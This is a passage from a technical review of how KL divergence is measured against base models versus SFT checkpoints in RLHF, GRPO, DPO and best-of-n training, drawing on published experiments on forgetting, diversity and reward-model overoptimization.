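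The training tasks were mathematics, science questions and tool use. For mathematics and science, the SFT demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement-learning runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had moved less from the base model than the SFT models and kept more of their accuracy on other benchmarks.

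Two further methods, tested on the science questions, helped identify the cause. One reinforced only the model's own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, and kept the model about as close to the base model as GRPO did. The other trained the model on fixed sets of right and wrong answers and behaved more like SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that training a model on its own samples keeps it close to the base model.

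Another experiment trained a small network to label images of digits as odd or even, accepting any digit label of the right parity. The starting network had learned to choose evenly among the five correct labels. One version of SFT taught it to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. A network that learned this perfectly would have a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.61 nats, from an even choice among the five labels, entirely because it had abandoned four equally good answers. When SFT instead used correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting network, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT therefore does not have to move a model far, and the distance depends on the demonstrations.

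Forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in this toy task, where 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.71 in the language models. Lambert's lecture quotes the 0.96 without saying that it comes from the toy task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO produced less divergence and less forgetting than SFT, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *RL's Razor* measures forgetting as lower accuracy on other benchmarks, so even a strong correlation would not show that KL predicts a loss of variety.

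A proof in the paper does help to interpret KL to base on tasks with checkable answers. The closest policy that is always correct drops the starting model's wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. For a single problem, its reverse KL from the starting model is

−log(the starting model's success rate)

This comes to 0.69 nats for a problem that the model solved half the time and 2.30 nats for one that it solved 10% of the time. If an always-correct policy diverges by more than this, the excess comes from changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, which could reflect a new format or a loss of alternatives.

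Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning reaches this closest policy under certain conditions, but they acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet them. In the toy GRPO runs, one of three equally correct outputs came to dominate, which shows that training can move a policy further than correctness requires.

Lambert's lecture includes a run that measures divergence from a pretrained model, OLMo 2 7B. The run applied GRPO directly to the base model, without SFT or a KL penalty. Over about a million sampled answers, the reward climbed while KL to base rose and then fluctuated. Because the run had no SFT stage, it cannot measure how much SFT contributes to divergence in a normal pipeline.

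### Where in an answer the divergence occurs

The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, with one version trained by SFT and two trained by reinforcement learning, DAPO and SimpleRL. The two reinforcement-learning versions answered competition mathematics problems, and the team measured how far each one's next-token distribution diverged from the base model's at every position. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and 98% for SimpleRL. SFT changed many more positions.

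The team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from the midpoint between them and can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. It stays finite even when one model gives a token zero probability, which the team needed because it had discarded each model's least likely tokens. But this limit hides very large differences. If the policy always chooses a token that has a probability of e^−10 under the base model, that adds 10 nats to KL to base but less than 0.7 to Jensen–Shannon divergence. A policy that differs from the base model at only 2% of positions could therefore still have a large KL to base.

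Changing the tokens at a few positions can also greatly affect accuracy. When the team inserted a small fraction of tokens from a model trained with reinforcement learning into the base model's answers, accuracy rose towards that of the trained model. Inserting a similarly small share of base-model tokens into the trained model's answers removed the gains.

For both reinforcement-learning versions, average divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem, and the later rise to formatting and the decision to stop. SFT's divergence also peaked at the start but stayed higher throughout.

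An early peak in divergence can also come from a change in response format. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained models to assess a request before answering it, while the base model answered immediately. Both tuned models, one aligned for safety and one not, diverged sharply from the base model at the first token. A plot of divergence by token position therefore cannot show by itself whether a model has lost possible ways to open a response or learned a new one.

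*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar early peak in divergence between a DPO model and its reference model. This is evidence about the effect of preference tuning, not the distance from the pretrained model.

The pattern also depends on the prompts. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a model trained for safety diverged strongly from its starting model throughout its answers to safety prompts, but only slightly on general ones. The paper averages the divergence at position k over answers that are at least k tokens long, so the averages at late positions include only the longer answers. To recover the total KL from this kind of curve, we multiply each position's average by the share of answers that reach that position, then add up the results. This works only if the tuned model generated the answers.

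*Sparse but Critical* also compares entropy before and after training. At the positions that SFT changed, the tuned model's entropy was much lower than the base model's, which suggests narrowing. The results for reinforcement learning were less uniform. Two DAPO runs on a smaller mathematics model used different limits on how far a single update could raise a token's probability. The looser limit changed more positions but left the policy with higher entropy at those positions than the stricter limit did.

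## How comparisons between methods change when divergence starts at the base model

Researchers use reward–KL plots to argue that one training method reaches a given reward with less divergence than another. Measuring KL from the base model instead of the SFT checkpoint leaves each policy's reward unchanged but shifts the policy along the KL axis. The size of the shift is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log-ratio of SFT to base-model probability. Because this average differs between policies, the shift can reverse the order of two methods and change the shape of the curve.

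### Where the best-known curves start

The best-known curves date from 2020 to 2024 and measure KL from the model where preference tuning began. Stiennon and colleagues plotted human preference against KL from their SFT model. One of their policies reached a KL of 250 nats on summaries limited to 48 tokens, an average of more than 5 nats per token.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL from the initial policy. They had no separate SFT stage. In the runs that crowdworkers evaluated during training, the initial policy was a 52-billion-parameter model after context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Bai and colleagues consider this much closer to prompting than to fine-tuning, so the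 policy they measure KL from is probably nearer to the pretrained model than an SFT checkpoint would be. They write the initial policy as π0 and at one point call it the "base LM", so readers could easily mistake it for the pretrained model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labelers with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies, starting each policy from the same kind of supervised fine-tuned (SFT) checkpoint, a GPT-3 model trained for two epochs on the InstructGPT demonstrations. They plotted the gold score against the square root of the KL divergence from that checkpoint, and shifted the rewards so that its average score was zero, which puts the checkpoint at the origin.

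*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also compared methods by their reward at each level of KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended Gao's curves to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences instead of the gold score. It measures KL from the reference model in the training loss, and for DPO that model is usually the SFT checkpoint.

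The wording of later papers can make it unclear that divergence was measured from a model that had already been through SFT. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats Gao's experiments as the closest empirical forerunner of its theory and describes their divergence as measured from the "base policy", which in those experiments is the SFT checkpoint.

The training objective does not determine which model KL is measured from in a plot. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement-learning runs but still measured KL from the SFT model. Bai and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and their KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from a policy's reward. Either group could have plotted the same policies by their KL from the pretrained model by scoring the same samples once more with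 that model.

### Methods that share an SFT checkpoint

Take two policies, π1 and π2, that reach the same reward from the same SFT checkpoint, and write L(π) for a policy's SFT log-ratio term. If π1 has the smaller KL to SFT, the two swap places on the plot from the base model when

L(π1) − L(π2) > KL(π2 || πS) − KL(π1 || πS)

The right side is π1's lead on the original plot. The left side is how much more strongly π1 favours the answers that SFT made more likely. The checkpoint's divergence from the base model cancels because both policies share it.

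The eight-answer example was built so that policies A and B swap places in this way. Wu and colleagues compared real methods on Reddit summaries. They tested P3O, their reinforcement-learning method that learns from the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, against PPO and a version of DPO that samples new answers during training. All three started from the same 6-billion-parameter SFT model. At the same reward, DPO's KL to SFT was 25% higher than P3O's.

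Suppose the P3O policy was 20 nats from the SFT checkpoint and the DPO policy was 25. P3O would lose its lead if its SFT log-ratio term exceeded DPO's by more than 5 nats. Over a 40-token summary, that is 0.125 nats per token, so SFT would have raised the probability of P3O's typical token by a factor about 13% larger than for DPO's. A difference this small is plausible, but the difference could just as well widen P3O's lead. To find out, we would need to score both policies' summaries under the SFT checkpoint and the base model.

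Measuring KL from the base model also changes the shape of the reward curves. Bai and colleagues explain their square-root pattern using KL from the initial policy, which starts at zero and cannot be negative, so it grows with the square of a small step. Reward is generally not at a peak or trough at the start, so it changes in direct proportion to the step. The change in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of KL.

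The argument does not work for KL to base, because KL to base is not smallest at the SFT checkpoint. A small step away from the checkpoint changes both KL to base and reward in proportion to the size of the step, so reward should follow a roughly straight line against KL to base near the checkpoint. If the reward favours answers that SFT made less likely, that line slopes downwards, and reward rises as the policy moves towards the base model.

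The formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted would also need to change. With d for the square root of KL and a and b for fitted constants, they found

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

Both formulas describe a gold score that rises and then falls, and R is zero at d = 0 by definition. If d were calculated from KL to the base model instead, it would be well above zero at the SFT checkpoint, where R is still zero.

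As an invented example, suppose the SFT checkpoint is 50 nats from the base model. Method 1 reaches a reward of R at a KL of R² nats from the checkpoint, and method 2 needs 25% more KL for the same reward. The log-ratio term grows by 2 nats per unit of reward for method 1 and by 1 nat for method 2.

| Reward | Method 1: KL to SFT | Method 2: KL to SFT | Method 1: KL to base | Method 2: KL to base |
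|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 53 | 52.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 58 | 57 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 74 | 74 |
| 6 | 36 | 45 | 98 | 101 |

Method 1 has lower KL at every reward when KL is measured from the fine-tuned (SFT) checkpoint. When KL is measured from the base model, method 1 is lower only above a reward of 4, and method 2 is lower below it. KL from the base model equals KL from the checkpoint plus a log-ratio term, which is the average log-ratio of checkpoint to base-model probability over the policy's outputs. Near the checkpoint, KL from the checkpoint is tiny for both methods, so the log-ratio term determines their order. Farther away, KL from the checkpoint grows faster than the log-ratio term, so method 1 is lower again. Changing the reference model is therefore most likely to reverse the order of two methods when their policies are lightly tuned.

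Measuring KL from the base model instead of the SFT checkpoint also changes which policy is optimal. The best policy under a penalty on KL to the SFT checkpoint reaches its reward with the least possible divergence from that checkpoint, but another policy can usually reach the same reward with less divergence from the base model. A method that uses this penalty therefore has an advantage when reward is plotted against KL to the SFT checkpoint, and it would lose some of that advantage if the plot used KL to the base model.

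### Methods that start from different checkpoints

When two methods start from different SFT checkpoints, the checkpoints' divergences from the base model no longer cancel when the methods are compared. For example, two policies can each be 10 nats from their own checkpoint while one checkpoint is 20 nats from the base model and the other is 80.

SFT checkpoints also differ in how much tuning came before them. Gao and colleagues applied SFT directly to pretrained GPT-3 models. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, started SFT for their Gemma models from versions Google had already instruction-tuned. Only their Mistral run started from a pretrained model. KL measured from the Gemma SFT checkpoints leaves out both the SFT stage itself and all of Google's earlier tuning.

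Even within one paper, equal KL values can describe different distances from pretraining. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL from each policy's SFT checkpoint. Beyond that point, further optimization against the reward model lowered the gold score. The two policies may still have been at different distances from their pretrained models when they reached the peak. Measuring KL from the pretrained models would not put them on a common scale either, because each size has its own base model.

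The Olmo 3 results cover two lines of training from one base model and show how much the starting point can matter. The next table gives the averages published by Karouzos and colleagues, plus a last column that we calculated from averaged embedding distances. The table measures diversity, not KL divergence.

| Line | Left after SFT (% of base model) | Left at the end (% of base model) | Left at the end (% of the line's own SFT checkpoint) |
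|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 38 | 100 |
| Instruct | 62 | 34 | 55 |

Think appears to keep all its diversity and Instruct to lose almost half when each is measured from its SFT checkpoint, but they finish four points apart when measured from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues found Think slightly ahead on 11 of the 15 tasks. The final average distances were 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, compared with 0.32 for the base model.

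Which set of percentages is more useful depends on what someone is choosing. The later stages removed much more diversity from the Instruct line, which matters when choosing a preference-tuning recipe, but someone choosing between the finished models would find them nearly equal in diversity.

For the Instruct line, "the SFT checkpoint" could mean Instruct-SFT or Think-SFT, because the developers trained the first from the second. If we use Think-SFT as the starting point for both lines, the finished Instruct model keeps 89% of its diversity (34 divided by 38). The same model has therefore kept 34%, 55% or 89% of its diversity, depending on which checkpoint we start from.

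### References that move during training

Some developers train in rounds and replace the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round. The logged KL to the current reference then returns to zero at each replacement, although the policy is still as far from the SFT checkpoint as it was before.

The hidden drift can be much larger than the sum of the logged values. Suppose the rewards of the SFT checkpoint's answers follow a normal distribution, and every round reaches its optimum with the same reward and β. If the policy moves 2 nats from the current reference in each round, its KL to SFT is 2 nats after one round, 8 after two and 18 after three. Each round shifts the policy in the same direction, so the shifts add up, and KL grows with the square of the total shift. In single reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues similarly found that KL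 from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

The drift doesn't have to keep growing like this if a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, because once the policy always answers correctly, drifting further can't increase its reward.

Xiong and colleagues compared a fixed reference model with one that changed during training. They trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. In each of three rounds, the model generated 30 solutions per problem, a program checked the final answers, and the researchers used a version of DPO to train the model on pairs of right and wrong solutions. Single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks was as follows.

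| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Three rounds, fixed reference | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Three rounds, reference updated each round | 83.9% | 51.2% |

Xiong and colleagues say that a fixed reference keeps the search near the SFT policy. Updating the reference limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total, so they treat it as maximizing reward without a KL penalty. They call the choice a trade-off between diversity and reward, and suspect that diversity matters less in mathematics because correct solutions are a small part of the possible outputs.

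However, diversity mattered during training. Xiong and colleagues note that when they updated the reference, the solutions quickly became less varied, which left DPO with less to learn from. They therefore drew 20 of the 30 solutions from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. With all 30 from the current model, final accuracy on MATH was 49.5% instead of 51.2%. A weaker penalty also seemed to reduce diversity. A coefficient of 0.01 gave the largest gain in the first round, but 0.1 gave the best final model.

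Preference tuning improved accuracy but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve. Xiong and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of n attempts was correct. By this measure, tuning helped only for small n, and above 16 attempts the tuned models and the SFT checkpoint performed about equally well.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how far the policy drifted. The share of correct solutions in the training samples rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. A policy could achieve that with a KL to SFT of only about 0.18 nats if it shifted probability from wrong solutions to right ones and changed nothing else. The divergence could be far larger if the policy also changed its wording or dropped some of its correct solutions.

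The reference can stay fixed even when training happens in rounds. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback, but trained each new policy from the initial model instead of continuing from the last policy. A new policy's KL from its initial model therefore reflects all the change it underwent during reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-n sampling

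Best-of-n changes the output without changing the model's weights, but its selected answers still form a distribution, and that distribution has a KL divergence from the sampled model. Researchers usually calculate it with a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16, this gives 1.84 nats. Gao and colleagues used the formula up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

To derive the formula, we rank all possible answers by reward and give each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n answers then has density n × u^(n−1), which is high near the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the formula. The result depends on n but not on the model or the reward, so the value is 1.84 nats whether we sample 16 answers from the base model, the SFT checkpoint or any other model.

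The formula is exact only if answers never tie in score and no single answer has a noticeable probability. Otherwise, several positions correspond to the same answer or the same score. Merging them cannot increase KL, so the formula becomes an upper bound.

The bound on best-of-n's KL is close for long texts scored by a learned reward model, since each text has a tiny probability and its own score. It can be far too high when a checker only marks answers right or wrong. If half of a model's answers are correct, best-of-16 almost always returns a correct one, and its KL is 0.69 nats, while the bound is 1.84. If 10% of the model's answers are correct, the KL of best-of-16 is 1.42 nats.

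The eight-answer example shows the effect of a very likely answer. Suppose the reward model now gives each of the eight answers a different score, and we keep the best of 16 samples.

| Model sampled | Highest-scoring answer | KL to the model sampled (nats) | KL to base (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Any of the eight | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.5 |
| SFT checkpoint | The favourite | 0.07 | 2.08 | 1.0 |
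| SFT checkpoint | A rarer one, with the favourite second | 0.33 | 1.66 | 1.5 |

The formula gives 1.84 nats for all three rows. In the second row, the highest-scoring answer is already the checkpoint's most likely answer, so selection hardly changes the output. In the third row, most batches of 16 do not contain the highest-scoring answer, so best-of-16 usually returns the checkpoint's most likely answer.

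For long texts, where the formula is nearly exact, the choice of which model to measure KL from matters even more. If the reward is unrelated to what SFT changed, selecting by reward leaves the average log-ratio unchanged, so the SFT log-ratio term equals the checkpoint's KL from the base model. If that KL is 50 nats, best-of-16 from the checkpoint is 51.84 nats from the base model, while best-of-16 from the base model is only 1.84 nats away. A plot of each method's KL from the model it samples would show both at 1.84 nats.

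Best-of-n also cannot make any answer more than n times as probable as under the sampled model. If SFT has reduced a good answer's probability to e^−40, best-of-16 will practically never return it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit in principle, but it must first sample the answer.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reach the point where that score began to fall. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms have optimized a policy. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour greatly.

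Measuring KL from the base model would not solve this problem, because the same irrelevant changes can increase that KL too. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

### Reasons to measure from the SFT checkpoint

The SFT checkpoint is a sensible reference point for KL when comparing preference-tuning methods to find which works best, because they all start from that checkpoint and any divergence from the base model during SFT happened before they were applied. KL to the base model would combine the effects of SFT and preference tuning. It also depends on the prompt format and on whether the base model's training data included the chat markers.

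A second reason is that distance from the SFT checkpoint can indicate when to stop trusting the reward model, because that model was usually trained on answers like the checkpoint's. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models gave similar scores early on, but later the one used in training gave higher scores because the policy had begun to exploit errors that the other did not share.

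Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared finished policies on questions from Bai's dataset. Their DPO policy had a slightly higher average reward than their P3O policy but a considerably higher KL from the SFT model. DPO's answers won 49.5% of comparisons when scored by the reward model, but only 45.4% when judged by GPT-4. They concluded that reward comparisons must be adjusted for KL in order to match GPT-4's judgements. A policy that moves back towards the base model could face the same problem, since it may produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

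The most direct evidence comes from the runs in which Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the SFT model, and a stronger penalty acted like stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. It also does not show that KL to SFT predicts the gold score better than KL to base would, because both divergences may have risen together in these runs. The gold score would then follow a smooth curve against either one.

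The best reference point for judging a reward model's reliability is the mixture of answers it was trained on, which can differ from what the SFT checkpoint produces. Bai and colleagues trained their later reward models partly on answers from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning, so those models should remain reliable further from the initial policy.

This second reason is weaker when a program can check the answers. Xiong and colleagues suspect that their updated reference worked better partly because checking a mathematical answer is more accurate than scoring a chat response. Their checker still sometimes rewarded faulty reasoning, because some models had memorized final answers. Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded solutions in which the model ignored an error in its code and still gave the correct answer.

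## Experiments that change the reference model or the SFT checkpoint

Changing the reference model can greatly change the quality of a policy's answers. It is much less clear whether this restores lost diversity, because most of these experiments scored only one answer per prompt. In 2022, OpenAI tried the most direct swap, penalizing InstructGPT's KL divergence from pretrained GPT-3 instead of from the fine-tuned checkpoint. This did not restore the abilities the model had lost during preference tuning, but adding pretraining text to that tuning restored many of them.

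### InstructGPT with GPT-3 as the reference

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made their models worse at several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage of text. They tried two remedies on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports raising the KL coefficient β as high as 2.0, 100 times the default, with GPT-3 as the reference model. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. Using the checkpoint from which PPO started as the reference gave similar results.

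The second remedy was to keep training on pretraining text during PPO, which adds this term to the objective:

γ × average of log π(x) over pretraining texts x

The 1.3-billion-parameter model recovered on both tests and lost little reward when γ was 20 or more. The final choice of γ was 27.8 for models of every size.

Their published scores show a less complete recovery. The F1 scores below, out of 100, measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

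| Model size | Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | SQuAD | No examples | 52.0 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| 1.3B | SQuAD | Few-shot | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| 1.3B | DROP | No examples | 17.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 1.3B | DROP | Few-shot | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| 175B | SQuAD | No examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| 175B | SQuAD | Few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
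| 175B | DROP | No examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| 175B | DROP | Few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

With worked examples in the prompt, pretraining text restored nearly all of the lost SQuAD score and more than half of the lost DROP score. Without examples, it did nothing for the smaller model and little for the larger one on DROP. Part of the remaining gap may come from format. If a tuned model answers in full sentences, its answers overlap less with a short correct answer, and examples would show it what form to use.

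The strong penalty's failure is odd. At β = 2, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by only e^0.5, or 1.6, so the optimal policy should stay close to GPT-3 unless rewards differ by many points. A policy that had returned to GPT-3 would have the same scores as GPT-3.

There are two likely explanations. First, the penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, so nothing directly kept the policy close to GPT-3 on reading-comprehension questions. Second, the policy started from a fine-tuned checkpoint and would have had to move back toward GPT-3 during a limited training run. Measuring each policy's KL to GPT-3 on both kinds of prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

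The pretraining term is also a KL penalty, because training on text minimizes a forward KL divergence, as in SFT. This divergence, KL(pretraining data || π), is large if the policy gives a low probability to any common kind of pretraining text, whether or not the policy produces such text. It differs from a penalty on KL to the base model in both its direction and the texts it covers, and the experiment changed both at once. Ouyang and colleagues credit the texts, concluding that the pretraining data distribution is critical for keeping the pretrained model's capabilities.

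None of this tests output diversity, because they sampled the written answers at temperature 0, which gives one answer per prompt.

### A lighter SFT checkpoint

Two of InstructGPT's bias tests come closer to measuring spread. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs each present two versions of a sentence, for example one with "he" and one with "she". Ouyang and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each model divided its probability between the two versions. The entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when all the probability is on one version. The averages for the 175-billion-parameter models were as follows.

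| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | Sentence alone | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender | Asks for a respectful completion | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Sentence alone | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Asks for a respectful completion | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

When the sentence stood alone, training on pretraining text brought the entropy back to GPT-3's level. When an instruction came first, entropy recovered only partly on Winogender, and on CrowS-Pairs it was lower than with ordinary PPO. This may mean that training on pretraining text restores the pretrained spread on inputs that look like pretraining text, but does less for instructions, which are what users of a tuned model mostly type. The evidence is thin, because there are only two tests and both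 involve choosing between two given sentences, a much narrower task than writing an answer.

The SFT baseline in the table and the checkpoint that PPO started from are different models. The baseline was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations. PPO's starting checkpoint, which was also its default KL reference, was trained for only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. PPO may therefore have started with more entropy than the baseline, so its higher entropy in the table may not mean that it recovered entropy that SFT had removed.

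This lighter checkpoint came from a small experiment on SFT. Ouyang and colleagues trained starting checkpoints for one or two epochs with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text, ran PPO from each, and asked people to rate the results. Only the 10% mix stood out, and the ratings seemed insensitive to the exact choice. If people like the final model about equally well either way, a developer could choose the starting checkpoint for its diversity. But we can't tell from the ratings which checkpoint was the most diverse, or whether any difference in diversity survived PPO.

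### Other references for DPO

In DPO, the reference sets how strongly each pair of answers affects training. Write Δ for the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, log[π(yw)/π(yl)], and Δref for the same quantity under the reference. DPO multiplies each pair's update by the weight

1 / (1 + e^(β(Δ − Δref)))

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight falls as the policy favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference does.

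*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* tested other reference models for training two SFT models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. The new references were two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. Length control removes the advantage of longer answers.

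| Starting model | Reference | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | (before DPO) | | 7.57 |
| Mistral SFT | Itself | 0.01 | 16.25 |
| Mistral SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1 | 20.25 |
| Mistral SFT | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.01 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | (before DPO) | | 8.50 |
| Tulu 2 | Itself | 0.02 | 10.46 |
| Tulu 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1 | 7.85 |
| Tulu 2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1 | 11.17 |

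A stronger reference helped when it came from the same family as the starting model. The paper suggests that the two need similar architectures or pretraining data, but offers no way to predict which pairs are compatible.

The best result looks a lot like copying the reference model. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scores 20.55, and the model trained against it reached 20.25. Even at β = 10, the trained model scored 18.74. At that setting, a pair's weight drops to 0.12 once the policy's log-odds exceed the reference's by only 0.2 nats, so training raises the policy to about the reference's own preference and then nearly stops. The preference labels add very little beyond what the reference already favoured. If the policy acquires a strong reference's preferences this effectively, it might also acquire a narrow reference's lack of diversity, which a benchmark that takes one answer per prompt would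 not detect.

The paper also trained the Mistral model with no reference, using the policy's own log-probability as the reward. In theory this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, or to using a uniform reference, so it would remove the checkpoint's preferences between equally good answers. The best score was 12.84, and the answers were about twice as long as DPO's. A third version used the SFT model's probability for the answer without its prompt, and scored 13.63. The reference evidently helps in some way besides passing on its preferences. Ziegler and colleagues had found the same with PPO, where replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus produced gibberish.

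These results do not tell us what would happen with the pretrained model as DPO's reference, but we can work out how training would begin. If the policy starts from the SFT checkpoint and the reference is the base model, then at the start

Δ − Δref = log[πS(yw)/π0(yw)] − log[πS(yl)/π0(yl)]

A pair gets a weight above 0.5 if SFT raised the rejected answer's probability by a larger factor than the preferred answer's. In the eight-answer example at β = 0.1, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if labelers prefer a rare answer to the favourite, and 0.39 if they prefer the favourite. If labelers choose each answer half the time, training therefore pulls the favourite's odds from 93:1 back towards the base model's even split.

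DPO has an advantage over PPO when the base model is the reference. During PPO, a penalty on KL to base would push the policy to drop a chat marker that the base model almost never writes. If both answers in a DPO pair contain the marker, the pair would not push the policy to drop it, because the marker's contributions to the two log-ratios largely cancel.

### Several references at once

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained DPO-style models against two or three references. Their method replaces the single reference with a weighted harmonic mean of several, which for two equally weighted models gives an answer the probability

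2 / (1/π1(y) + 1/π2(y))

Le and colleagues used chat and instruct versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 1.5. On three small preference datasets, with two pairings of models, their method was between 0.3 and 6.5 percentage points better than ordinary DPO at identifying which of two answers people had preferred. This accuracy is calculated from the log-ratio between the policy and the combined reference, so it measures how well the two together can rank existing answers and does not directly measure the variety of new ones. On general benchmarks, they report an average gain of 1.2% over DPO.

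Three features of this method would hinder a developer who wanted to use it to restore diversity by adding the base model as a second reference beside the SFT checkpoint.

The first is the harmonic mean itself. If the base model's probability is 0.1 and the SFT model's is e^−40, their equally weighted harmonic mean is only about 2 × e^−40 before rescaling, while their geometric mean is about e^−21.

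The method also clips the log-probability of each additional reference to within a set percentage of the first reference's. Le and colleagues added this because very different references made training unstable. If the limit is 10% and the SFT checkpoint, as the first reference, gives an answer a log-probability of −40, the method uses −36 for the base model, even if its true value is −2.3.

Finally, the method gives more weight to references that distinguish more sharply between the two answers in a pair. In the eight-answer example, the SFT checkpoint separates the favourite from a rare answer by 4.53 nats and the base model does not separate them at all, so the checkpoint would get all the weight. Real base models have preferences, but a checkpoint that has become more concentrated will often have stronger ones. This rule makes sense if a confident reference is usually right about quality,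 but it is counterproductive if the goal is to weaken the checkpoint's preferences between equally good answers.

### The case against a narrow reference

Cha and Cho argue that developers should choose a reference for its recall, meaning how much of the desired range of outputs it still covers. A common shortcut for making a small model is to distil a large one, by training the small model on text the large one wrote, and then apply preference tuning to the small model. Distillation tends to keep the common kinds of output and lose the rare ones, so the small model is a narrow reference. Cha and Cho recommend tuning the large model first and distilling it afterwards.

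They describe two ways in which a narrow reference could block a desirable but rare answer. One is a "sampling trap", in which the policy starts near the reference, seldom produces the answer, and so is seldom rewarded for it. This part of the argument is sound, and it applies equally if SFT made the answer rare. Training with DPO on pairs of answers written by other models would avoid the trap, because the policy could learn from the rare answer without having to sample it.

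The other is a "learning trap", in which the reference suppresses the answer even when it does appear in training. For PPO, Cha and Cho point out that the penalty β log(π/πref) grows without limit as the reference's probability approaches zero, which is true if the policy's probability stays fixed. But a policy that starts as a copy of the reference incurs no penalty at the start, however rare the answer is. As the answer becomes more common, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the increase. In their language-model experiment, β was 0.7 and rewards could reach about 8.5. At the optimum, a reward advantage of that size offsets odds of about 180,000 to 1. A strongly rewarded answer can therefore overcome a small probability under the reference, but not one as small as e^−40.

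### Whether DPO's updates vanish for rare preferred answers

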